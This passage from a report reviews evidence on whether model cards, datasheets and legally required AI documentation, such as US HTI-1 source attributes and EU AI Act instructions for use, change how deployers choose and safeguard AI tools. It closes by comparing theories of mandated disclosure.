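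Organisations that build products on a general-purpose model have another reason to look beyond its card, because the model's developer can't test in advance for every quality that matters in those products. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who do this work in fields such as healthcare, law and education. The qualities they have to judge depend on the product and are often hard to define, so deployers would need to run their own tests even if the card were excellent.

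None of these interviews shows how often a model card changes a decision. The interviewers were mostly interested in leaderboards and testing, so some participants may have used cards without mentioning them.

### What readers make of the documents

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people to think aloud as they explored model documents. Ten were experts in machine learning, language technology or AI ethics. The other 20 were analysts who used models at work but had no formal training in machine learning.

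The experts compared three documents about a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative: a standard model card, a report on how well the model did on different subsets of the data, and a mock-up of an interactive card. In the interactive card, readers could try their own sentences, upload their own data and choose groups of examples to examine. Only six of the ten experts already knew about model cards.

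The experts doubted that the standard card would suit everyone. One called it "fantastic for an engineer" but wasn't sure it would serve that engineer's clients. Others objected to unexplained jargon, or wanted advice on what to look at and why a figure mattered. Crisan and colleagues conclude from their work with both groups that interactive features can help non-experts understand a model if designers also give enough guidance.

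An interactive card would also let a deployer run a small test while reading. A hospital could upload old patient records to a sepsis predictor's card and see how the predictor performs on its own patients, which the developer couldn't have documented. But the study collected opinions about the documents and didn't compare the decisions people made with each one. Opinions can mislead, since readers liked the leaflet summary even though it didn't help them.

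People who work with datasets often can't find the facts they need. For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people in seven countries who work with speech recordings or similar data. Someone building a speech recogniser needs to know whose voices a dataset contains, because the system may work badly for people whose voices are rare in the dataset. One participant described searching deep into a dataset for this kind of information and sometimes not finding it. Reid and Williams also examined the documents for nine voice datasets and found them hard to compare.

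This matches a larger interview study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, which Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) cite in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. The study found that the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient" for teams to understand the data. If so, many readers fail at the step of finding what they need, as patients often do with medicine leaflets. But the information a patient needs is usually somewhere in the leaflet, whereas a dataset's creators may never have recorded the information a team needs.

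### A datasheet for a flawed set of photographs

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. The 23 participants were engineers, students and others who worked with machine learning, with 3.5 years of experience on average. Boyd asked them to plan a project for a jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces on its cameras, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour.

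Participants received 171 photographs, supposedly a random sample from a larger dataset. Boyd had deliberately chosen too many pictures of men (71%) and of white people (89%), so a system trained on them might work worse for everyone else. The project raised other problems, including customers' privacy and the risk of punishing people for crimes they hadn't committed.

Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. It stated that the photos came from a website with mostly white, male users, and that the people in them hadn't necessarily agreed to this use. All participants had about 25 minutes to work out whether and how to use the data while thinking aloud. Boyd then asked about their plans and the limits of the data, and finally whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

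| When the participant first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without one (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without prompting | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Without prompting, 64% of the datasheet group and 33% of the other group raised an issue. The difference is large, but the groups were small. If datasheets had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about one time in five.

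The way participants used the datasheet makes it more plausible that it had a real effect. Ten of the 11 read at least part of it, and four first mentioned an issue while reading it. One engineer joked that much of it had nothing to do with the task, but then reported "starting to feel uncomfortable" on reading that no one had analysed how using the data would affect the people in it. A developer who honestly answers "no" to a question in the documentation can therefore still raise a concern for the reader.

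The datasheet also reassured one participant, who took its existence as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns. That participant then read it critically and spent longer thinking about ethical issues than anyone else, but a busier reader might have felt reassured without reading it closely.

To some extent, Boyd was testing whether people notice a problem when a document points it out. But three of the six times that participants noticed an issue while reading the datasheet, they were reading a technical passage, such as how the creators had selected the photos. Some people in the other group may have thought of the same issues without mentioning them. Everyone in that group named at least one by the end of the interview. The datasheet may have worked partly by suggesting that ethics was part of the task, which would be useful in a workplace too.

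### What the engineers planned to do

Participants' plans are the closest Boyd's experiment came to measuring a decision, and they are not clear evidence that the datasheet helped. All four participants who considered looking for a different dataset had the datasheet, though at least one of them had a technical reason, preferring images from the shops' own cameras. But four of the six participants who suggested involving a person in the system's decisions had no datasheet, and neither did the only participant who considered stopping the project.

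These numbers are too small to show that a datasheet encourages one response and discourages another. Many of the ideas also came up only in the interview, after Boyd's questions prompted them, and participants made too few decisions on their own for Boyd to compare the groups.

Participants who noticed a problem didn't necessarily know how to fix it. Many wanted to change the mix of people in the photos, but they disagreed about the right mix. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, some wanted it to match the US population, and some wanted equal numbers from each group. Several would have collected more photos. One participant, who had no datasheet, started looking for software to darken the skin of the white people in the existing photos.

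Boyd's study doesn't directly connect datasheets with "improved practice", although Reid and Williams say it does. Participants didn't have to carry out their plans or defend them to a client. They were also considering data for training a model, which developers do more often than deployers. They had only a few documents to look at and nothing else to do, so the share who opened the datasheet would probably be lower at work. Three participants remarked on the datasheet's length and went to look at something else, but all three came back to it when they had questions about the data.

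The experiment also suggests that asking engineers about ethical issues could get them to raise some, with less work than writing a datasheet. Eight people without a datasheet said nothing about ethics while working, but all eight named an issue when Boyd interviewed them. Boyd proposes that organisations ask engineers at irregular intervals as they work, because people might get into the habit of answering "no" to a question on every form.

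### New cards for 42 models

Liang and colleagues ran the only large experiment on model cards themselves, alongside their audit of Hugging Face. They chose 42 of the site's 5,000 most downloaded models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. That left little time for new tests, so the cards probably summarised what was already known about each model.

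The team added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. The comparison group was 92 models with similarly poor documentation.

| Change in average weekly downloads | First batch (26 models) | Second batch (16 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with new cards | up 2.2% (95% confidence interval: down 1.5% to up 5.9%) | up 29.0% (up 10.6% to up 47.5%) |
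| Comparison models | up 2.4% (up 0.5% to up 4.4%) | no significant change |

The 29% rise comes from only 16 models, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect on the average. In this batch, the difference from the models that got no new card was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but in the larger batch the cards made no visible difference. Weighting the two results by the number of models gives an average rise of about 12%, but the batches differ too much for this to be a reliable estimate of a new card's effect.

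Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid the effect in the first batch because fewer people were downloading models. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving, on 24 November that year, was within three weeks of both uploads, and a general drop in downloads should have affected the comparison models too.

The choice of models is another reason for caution. Liang and colleagues picked the comparison models at random from those that met their criteria, but they don't report choosing the models that got new cards at random. If the employee wrote cards for models that seemed more interesting or easier to describe, those models might have gained users anyway. Comparing each model with its own earlier downloads accounts for lasting differences in popularity, but not for a rise that was about to happen. The researchers call for larger, randomised studies.

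### Why downloads are the wrong outcome

Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that model cards lead to suitable uses. A good card could reduce downloads by deterring people whose plans don't suit the model. In an invented example, 1,000 teams download a model each week, and 300 of them plan an unsuitable use. A new card deters 200 of those 300 and attracts 100 more teams with suitable uses. Downloads fall by 10%, but the number of teams with suitable uses rises from 700 to 800.

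Conversely, a card that made a model look trustworthy without explaining where it fails could lead more people to download it, including some who shouldn't. The experiment can't distinguish this from a real improvement, or show whether the people who downloaded a model read its card, tested the model or added any other safeguard.

A download doesn't show that someone put the model to use. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, checked how many of 2.56 million models on Hugging Face appeared in public applications on the site, such as demonstrations that anyone can try. Only 2.2% did. The share was 6.3% among models that were in the top quarter for downloads or likes but that nobody had used to build another model. These figures miss applications that companies run privately, so many more models may be in use, but they show that popularity is only loosely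 connected to visible use.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to appear in a public application if its developer had stated its task, software library and licence. This held after they adjusted for downloads, likes and several other characteristics. Missing details may put off people building applications, or careful developers may both provide these details and make models that are easier to use. The three details help someone get a model running but don't describe where it fails.

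Comparing the cards of popular and unpopular models doesn't by itself show whether documentation attracts users. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models and found that 12 discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. These sections might attract users, but developers may also write more once they have many users to answer to.

### Whether writing a card changes its author

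Writing a model card could also make a developer think harder about the model. Gebru and colleagues hoped datasheets would have this effect on dataset creators.

Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that puts the model card in the program where data scientists write and run their code. It prompts them to fill in the card while they develop a model, especially the ethics sections, and helps them keep it up to date. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, data scientists who had the tool took a better approach to documentation and considered ethical concerns and the model's context more deliberately.

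This evidence is encouraging but limited. Sixteen people are too few for a precise estimate, and participants may take prompts more seriously in a laboratory than they would when a real project is running late. The study tested a tool that encourages people to write a better card, so it can't show whether writing an ordinary card has the same effect. More careful thought would benefit a deployer only if it led the developer to fix the model or disclose a problem.

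Boyd's interviews indirectly support the idea that questions make people think. Of the eight participants without a datasheet who needed prompting, three raised an ethical issue before Boyd mentioned ethics, after questions about a plan's limits or about what a model trained on the data would be useful for. A model card template contains similar questions for its author. But Boyd's participants could answer freely, whereas a developer who writes down a serious limitation may put off customers.

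When a card is written and who writes it probably matter as well. The Hugging Face employee who wrote 42 cards could not improve the models, because other people had already trained and released them. If a company asks someone outside the development team to write the card just before release, it may get a clear document but lose most of the benefit to the model.

Developers also need time and permission to act on what they notice. The review of 22 empirical studies found that people who document AI systems often lack incentives and resources, and that the work fits badly with their usual software development. Some also face pressures that make it hard to act on ethical concerns. One of Boyd's participants said it was important "to be able to raise your voice without losing your job". A template can prompt an engineer to write that a sepsis predictor misses many surgical patients, but a manager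 may still decide whether to delay the release to fix it.

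## Rules that made developers give deployers model documents

Laws can require developers to give deployers the facts that voluntary model cards often leave out. The United States has required this for health-record software since January 2025, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union is introducing a similar duty across many industries. So far, there is no good evidence that the documents required by either rule change which uses or safeguards deployers choose.

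### What US health-record software has to show

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency, runs a certification programme for health-record software. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. Nearly all US general hospitals use certified software, according to a letter to the government from the California Department of Justice (2026).

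In January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which extended certification to predictive AI. By the end of that year, developers had to make 31 source attributes available for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, that they supplied with certified software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's repeal, these attributes include who built the tool and who funded it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it.

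Users must be able to read the attributes in plain language, but not necessarily on the same screen as the alert. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers can display them directly, put them behind a click, or link to another page. Users can also record and change attributes, so a hospital could add the results of its own tests.

ONC expected hospitals to use this information to choose more accurate tools. For sepsis alone, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals switching to predictors that miss fewer cases. The estimate depended on hospitals acting on the documents they received.

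### Why the agency is ending the requirement

On 29 December 2025, three days before the requirement's first anniversary, ONC proposed removing the source attributes. The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), better known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. According to Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, the final rule removes 14 and revises seven others. Although the final rule cuts fewer criteria than ONC proposed, it does remove the source attributes.

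The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for three instructions that start on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the end date for the source attributes. Developers' separate duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools ends on the same day.

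In the proposal, ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient or untested algorithm, or to test an algorithm on local data. It concluded that it had wrongly assumed hospitals would find the attributes valuable when deciding whether to use a tool.

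ONC offered little evidence that people weren't reading the attributes. It cited developers' reports that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them. Those reports came from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to comply, in an April 2025 letter, less than four months after the deadline.

Elsewhere in the same proposal, ASTP/ONC cited developers' own figures to show that clinicians routinely use a feature for combining patients' records from different sources. These included 66 million medications that customers of one company, Epic, had checked this way. The proposal gives no such count for the source attributes, although developers can evidently count how often people use some parts of their software.

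Nonalgorithmic reports that the final rule makes the stronger claim that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. The commentary accepts this claim but gives no usage figures to support it. The claim is plausible because a doctor treating a patient has little time to read about a model's training data, but it covers only one group of possible readers.

ONC also had reasons for the repeal that didn't depend on who read the attributes. A January 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or withdraw rules that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. Developers of certified software complained that the requirements held back innovation and that technology companies outside the programme could sell similar tools without meeting them. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that the documents failed, since ONC might have removed the requirement even if some hospitals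 had used the documents well.

The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). That total covers every criterion the rule removes or revises, so it isn't an estimate of what the source attributes cost. Most developers had already paid to build the displays, so from now on they mainly save the cost of keeping the information up to date and producing it for new tools.

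### Committees as readers

Most of the public comments on this part of HTI-5 opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some objected that ONC had looked for the wrong readers, and that the attributes mainly serve the people who choose, buy and check the safety of a hospital's tools.

AMIA's *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) makes this case in the most detail. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, represents more than 6,000 people who work with health data, including clinicians and researchers. It says health systems can use the information to evaluate tools centrally and then advise their clinicians on how to use them. It adds that health systems already ask current and prospective suppliers for model cards when they consider adopting AI.

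If AMIA is right, counting how many clinicians open a card would badly understate its influence. Suppose six members of a hospital's AI committee read the card for a sepsis predictor, and none of the 2,000 clinicians who later see its alerts do. Only 0.3% of possible readers have opened the card, but those six may have decided whether the hospital uses the predictor and on which wards.

In a guide to AI governance at academic medical centres, *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* describes a checklist for new clinical AI tools that requires the source attributes. A supplier that can't provide them is breaking the certification rules, and the guide warns that the hospital takes on part of the risk. It also says the requirement led several large centres to adopt model cards for tools they build themselves. That would be a change in how hospitals work, although a committee can require a document without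 letting it change a decision.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, based his objection partly on an inquiry into hospitals' use of algorithms. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on suppliers' assurances that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how the models worked, because suppliers treated important details as trade secrets. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

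These answers show that hospitals lacked information. They don't show that source attributes fixed the problem, because the inquiry began in August 2022, more than two years before developers had to provide the attributes. Source attributes are the supplier's own statements about its product, so a hospital that only reads them is still relying on the supplier. They help more if the hospital compares them with its own results or holds the supplier to them in a contract.

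The California Department of Justice also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians said information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data.

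Both surveys measured whether people want information, but people who value a label don't necessarily read it. AMIA concedes that its own physician members may not always look at how a developer trained a tool, even though they say they wouldn't trust the tool without the chance to do so. If they don't look, the attributes might increase doctors' trust in a tool even if nobody had checked whether the tool deserved it.

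### What a year without evidence can show

AMIA asked ONC how it had searched for evidence and what monitoring it had used to decide that the requirement wasn't working. AMIA acknowledged that there was too little evidence to tell how well the requirement worked, and argued that this was a reason to wait.

Even if the attributes had improved some decisions, little public evidence of it would probably exist after a year. A hospital that reads a card and decides against a sepsis predictor has no reason to announce the decision, and its contract may stop it from discussing the product. Researchers would need time to collect data from several hospitals, analyse them and publish.

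The lack of published evidence should change people's minds very little, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the attributes improved decisions. If they did, there might be a 90% chance that nobody would have published evidence of it within a year. If they didn't, there would be no such evidence to publish. Finding none after a year should then lower the estimate only from 50% to 47%. After five years of active research, the chance of finding no evidence despite a real benefit might be 30%, and finding none would lower the estimate from 50% to 23%.

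The requirement's supporters also lack evidence. They can't point to a hospital that rejected a bad tool because of its source attributes, and ONC's $3 billion estimate was a forecast. Whether to keep the rule depends partly on who should have to prove their case. Someone who thinks regulators must justify every cost would remove it, while someone more worried about unsafe algorithms would keep it until researchers had studied it properly.

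Before deciding, ONC could have asked developers how often people opened the attributes and what jobs those people had. It could also have asked a sample of hospital committees what they had done with the attributes. Usage counts would have tested the claim that nobody was reading them, though on their own they wouldn't have shown whether decisions improved.

### How many hospitals test predictive tools themselves

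ONC hoped the attributes would encourage hospitals to test tools on local patients, among other safeguards, and surveys show that many were already doing so before the requirement began. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

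Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test. The others may benefit most from a developer's document because they can't easily produce the information themselves, but they may also have fewer people who can interpret it.

Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 79% got at least some from their health-record software supplier. The source attributes requirement later covered those models, so it applied to a large part of the market.

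ONC's own analysis of the next survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), found more testing. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those hospitals, 82% reported testing it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two analyses may have counted hospitals differently, so the difference between their results is a poor measure of how much practice changed in a year.

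Neither survey connects testing with the documents a hospital received, and both took place before developers had to provide the attributes, so they are useful mainly as a baseline. If a later survey found that 85% of hospitals tested for accuracy, most of those hospitals would probably have tested without the requirement.

The surveys also don't show how good the tests were or what hospitals did with the results. A hospital could count as testing whether it checked one model once or tested every model each year and switched off those that performed badly.

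A thorough local test can reveal much more than a supplier's figures. Wong and colleagues (2021), whose study California's letter cites, tested Epic's widely used sepsis predictor on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and was clearly less accurate than Epic had reported. The most valuable effect of a model document may therefore be to prompt such a test, but no survey has measured this effect.

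### What hospitals can do after the repeal

After 28 December, developers can still publish source attributes and hospitals can demand them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates a model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital with one realistic supplier may have to accept whatever that supplier offers.

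AMIA worries that developers could charge extra for features they no longer have to provide. The NRHA, which represents rural health care in the United States, told ONC that rural hospitals had made significant investments to comply with HTI-1. The EHR Association (2026), which represents software companies, was still studying the final rule when it came out but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

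According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age. California's attorney general objects that this will be harder without the attributes, since a hospital usually has to learn from the developer what data a model uses.

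Some facts will come only from a hospital's own records, whatever a developer discloses. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. A deployer can use the clinicians' approval rate to see how much human review matters, though it isn't an error rate for the AI, because a cautious system might pass all its doubtful cases to a person. No document written before the tool was in use could have included that rate.

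### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than the US rule because it also puts duties on deployers. It applies most strictly to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices.

The developer of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use. They have to cover:

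- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, including for particular groups of people where appropriate
- foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm
- the kind of input data it needs
- how people should oversee it
- how to maintain it

This list resembles Mitchell and colleagues' template for model cards but includes more about what the deployer should do. The instructions for a sepsis predictor would have to explain how staff can interpret its score and when they should overrule it. None of the ten model cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues read closely explained how a person could oversee or override the model.

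Deployers must take measures to use the system according to the instructions. They must also monitor how it works, tell the developer about serious incidents and assign trained people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's purpose. When data protection law requires them to assess the system's effect on privacy, they must use the developer's information to do so. Deployers that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

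A deployer can also become legally responsible as the developer if it changes what a system is for. For example, a hospital that used a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first might have to write the instructions and meet the other requirements for a high-risk system itself. This gives organisations a strong reason to find out what a developer intended, one that readers of a voluntary model card don't have.

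A legal duty to follow instructions doesn't ensure that people follow them. Doctors sometimes prescribed against boxed warnings even though patients could sue them. A duty is easier to enforce when the instruction is specific. An inspector can check whether a hospital used a predictor on children when the developer had ruled that out, but would struggle to prove that staff had ignored advice to "use clinical judgement".

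The Act requires instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear, and to make sense to deployers. Unlike EU law on medicine package leaflets, it doesn't require developers to test the instructions on readers. Developers could therefore meet all these requirements with instructions in which hospital staff can't find the fact they need.

### When the EU duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. Amendments in 2026 postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that developers need weren't ready. The rules for general-purpose models had already taken effect.

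| Duty | Who receives the document | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| US source attributes | Users of certified health-record software | 1 January 2025 to 28 December 2026 |
| EU documentation of general-purpose models | Companies that build AI systems on them | Since 2 August 2025, or from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| EU instructions for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
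| EU instructions for high-risk AI in regulated products | Deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

A sepsis predictor that counts as a medical device would normally be in the last group, so the Act may not entitle European hospitals to instructions for it until August 2028. However, the rules on medical devices already require some information for users.

Because the high-risk duties haven't begun, nobody can yet measure whether deployers follow the instructions or whether the instructions change what they do. Some developers may be preparing documents early, but they are unlikely to be typical of the companies that will have to comply.

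### Documents for companies that build on general-purpose models

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model needs information from the model's developer before it can write its own instructions. The AI Act therefore requires the developer to give the company documentation that lets it understand the model's abilities and limitations and meet its own legal duties. The documentation must cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, the form and maximum size of inputs, how to integrate the model into other software, and the type and origin of its training data.

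The Act's minimum list doesn't specifically include test results or failure rates. A company using the model could argue that it needs them to understand the model's limitations, but the developer may not have tested for the failures that matter most in the company's product.

Developers don't have to publish the documentation. Those who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, released in July 2025, agree to give it to companies that build on their models, and normally to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days. Most developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duty to provide documentation, unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

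The duty also only helps companies that turn a model into an AI system. A clinic whose staff use an ordinary chatbot to draft letters is a deployer, so it has no right to these documents. It would have to rely on what the chatbot's maker publishes or on its own tests.

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, so companies have had only a few months to see how strictly it will enforce the duty. Researchers will also find it hard to study documents that developers share privately. They could count the developers that have signed the code, but they would need access to the companies that receive the documentation to find out whether it changes a product's design or safeguards.

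## How far the label findings carry over to deployers

Without direct measurements of how often model documents change deployers' decisions, any forecast must rely on studies of other documents and readers. How far those findings apply to deployers depends on why disclosures succeed or fail, and researchers disagree about that.

### Two theories of disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that laws requiring disclosure mostly fail because the method itself is flawed. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred such laws, covering businesses from payday lenders to dog breeders. For such a law to work, lawmakers have to choose a problem that information can solve and pick the right facts to disclose. Companies then have to gather and present those facts properly, and customers have to read, understand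 and use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think this rarely happens, partly because people dislike studying decisions and partly because every disclosure competes with all the others for their attention. Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Their main concern is inexperienced people dealing with experienced companies, which doesn't describe a hospital with its own data scientists. But they doubt that expertise helps much. Their example is from the 1960s, when FBI agents questioned staff and students at Yale after a protest against the military draft. Every man gave up his legal rights despite a warning, and regretted it once he understood what he had done. The example is a poor match for a hospital, which has months to study a purchase and can take advice.

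Ben-Shahar and Schneider also reject the idea that a few expert readers protect everyone else by forcing companies to improve. Experts may not read the documents either, and a company can offer a better deal to those who do. A large hospital group might similarly negotiate its own guarantees for a sepsis predictor while small hospitals get the standard product.

Critics think Ben-Shahar and Schneider go too far in rejecting mandated disclosure. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* says they ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepts much of their case against documents that need careful study, such as the 49 separate disclosures at a typical mortgage closing. He thinks it applies less to simple signals that influence quick judgements, and he wants researchers to test each disclosure instead of presuming that it fails. On this view, model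 cards are among the documents to which Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism most applies, because they need careful reading.

Fung, Weil and colleagues are more hopeful in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004). They argue that people use information if it helps them reach their own goals, if they can understand it, and if it arrives at a time and place that fits how they already make decisions. The company that disclosed it then has to notice customers' reactions and find it worthwhile to respond. They rated eight American policies by whether users and companies changed as policymakers had intended.

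| Rating | Policies |
|---|---|
| Highly effective | Company financial reports, restaurant hygiene grades, banks' reports on who gets mortgages |
| Moderately effective | Nutrition labels, factories' reports of toxic emissions, information on hazardous chemicals at work |
| Ineffective | Hospital report cards on medical errors, advance notice of factory closures |

Patients mostly ignored the hospital report cards because they relied on their doctors, friends and family, and often had little choice of hospital. The mortgage reports had more influential readers. Community groups used them to pressure banks, and regulators considered them when banks wanted to merge. This theory predicts that a model card will have more influence on a purchasing committee about to vote than on a nurse who has just received an alert.

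In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen disclosure policies and found that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. They therefore agree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider that disclosure can fail in many ways, but they think better design can often prevent failure. Their theory that a policy works when it suits its users is hard to disprove, because anyone who sees a policy working can conclude that it must have suited its users. They also chose their ratings after the results were known.

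### What restaurant hygiene grades achieved

The hygiene grades seemed to be the best evidence for the hopeful theory. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants post the grade from their latest inspection, an A, B or C, in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, though each city within the county could decide whether to adopt it. Diners could see the grade as they chose where to eat.

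Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a 2003 paper, reported three results:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene had made no difference to revenue before.
- Hospital admissions for illnesses carried by food fell by 20%.

Their argument depended on the fall in hospital admissions. Scores might have risen because kitchens were cleaner, or because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. The drop in admissions suggested that kitchens really were cleaner.

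Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found a different explanation. They had believed the result until, while planning a trial of hygiene grades around Seattle, they noticed that admissions vary too erratically for such a trial to detect even a 20% fall reliably. They then collected 26 years of California hospital records, which showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California a few years before grading began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994.

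Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped the outbreak. Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. Admissions fell by about 17% in both places, so this comparison showed no effect of the grades. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, they found almost the same apparent effect there.

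In a reply with the same main title, Jin and Leslie (2019) acknowledge that the fall in Los Angeles is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) consider this unlikely because admissions fell just as far and as fast in the other counties, although inspectors needed months to grade the restaurants in Los Angeles. The main source of the outbreak appeared to be a single large egg ranch, and safer eggs would have reduced illness across the region.

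The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, but the grades may still have had some effect on health. In an earlier version of their re-analysis, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note that the sounder methods could miss even a substantial effect.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results for revenue and inspection scores. Other evidence suggests that diners react to the scores. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with the others. A special alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. But without the fall in illness, higher inspection scores are much weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. Fung, Graham and Weil's Transparency Policy Project mentions signs that inspectors grew more lenient over time.

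Hygiene grades probably affect where people eat, but it is unclear whether they make the food safer. Even when a disclosure fits its users' routines, its effect on the harm it was meant to reduce can be uncertain.

### When a fact changes a decision

Neither theory specifies how much a fact has to change someone's mind before they act. A simple decision model does. Suppose a hospital could pay 50,000 for a safeguard that fully prevents a loss of 1,000,000. The safeguard is worth buying if

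risk of the loss × 1,000,000 > 50,000

which is true when the risk is above 5%. The hospital starts out believing that the risk is 2%.

| Hospital's estimate after reading the card | Expected loss without the safeguard | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | Don't buy |
| 4% | 40,000 | Don't buy |
| 8% | 80,000 | Buy, for an expected saving of 30,000 |

The hospital learns something from a card that doubles its estimate from 2% to 4%, but its decision stays the same. If the card raises the estimate to 8%, the hospital buys the safeguard. If the hospital had started at 12%, it would have bought the safeguard anyway, so a card that raised the estimate to 20% would not change the decision. This is one reason a reader can understand a document perfectly and behave as before. It also fits the evidence from Chile, where warnings changed cereal sales most when they contradicted what shoppers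 believed.

Boilerplate such as the warning that a model "may generate harmful content" is about equally likely to appear in the card of a model that will cause the loss and in the card of one that won't, so a rational reader's estimate of the risk stays at about 2%. To raise that estimate above 5%, a statement has to be at least 2.6 times as likely to appear in the first card as in the second. A sentence such as "misses half of sepsis cases after surgery" is much more likely to appear if the predictor has that fault.

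The model also shows when a card is worth reading. Suppose one card in five would raise the hospital's estimate to 8%, and the other four would lower it to 0.5%. Reading the card then has a one-in-five chance of saving 30,000, so its expected value is 6,000, easily enough to pay for two hours of an engineer's time. But if the hospital expects only boilerplate, reading the card is worth nothing, and it is sensible to ignore it.

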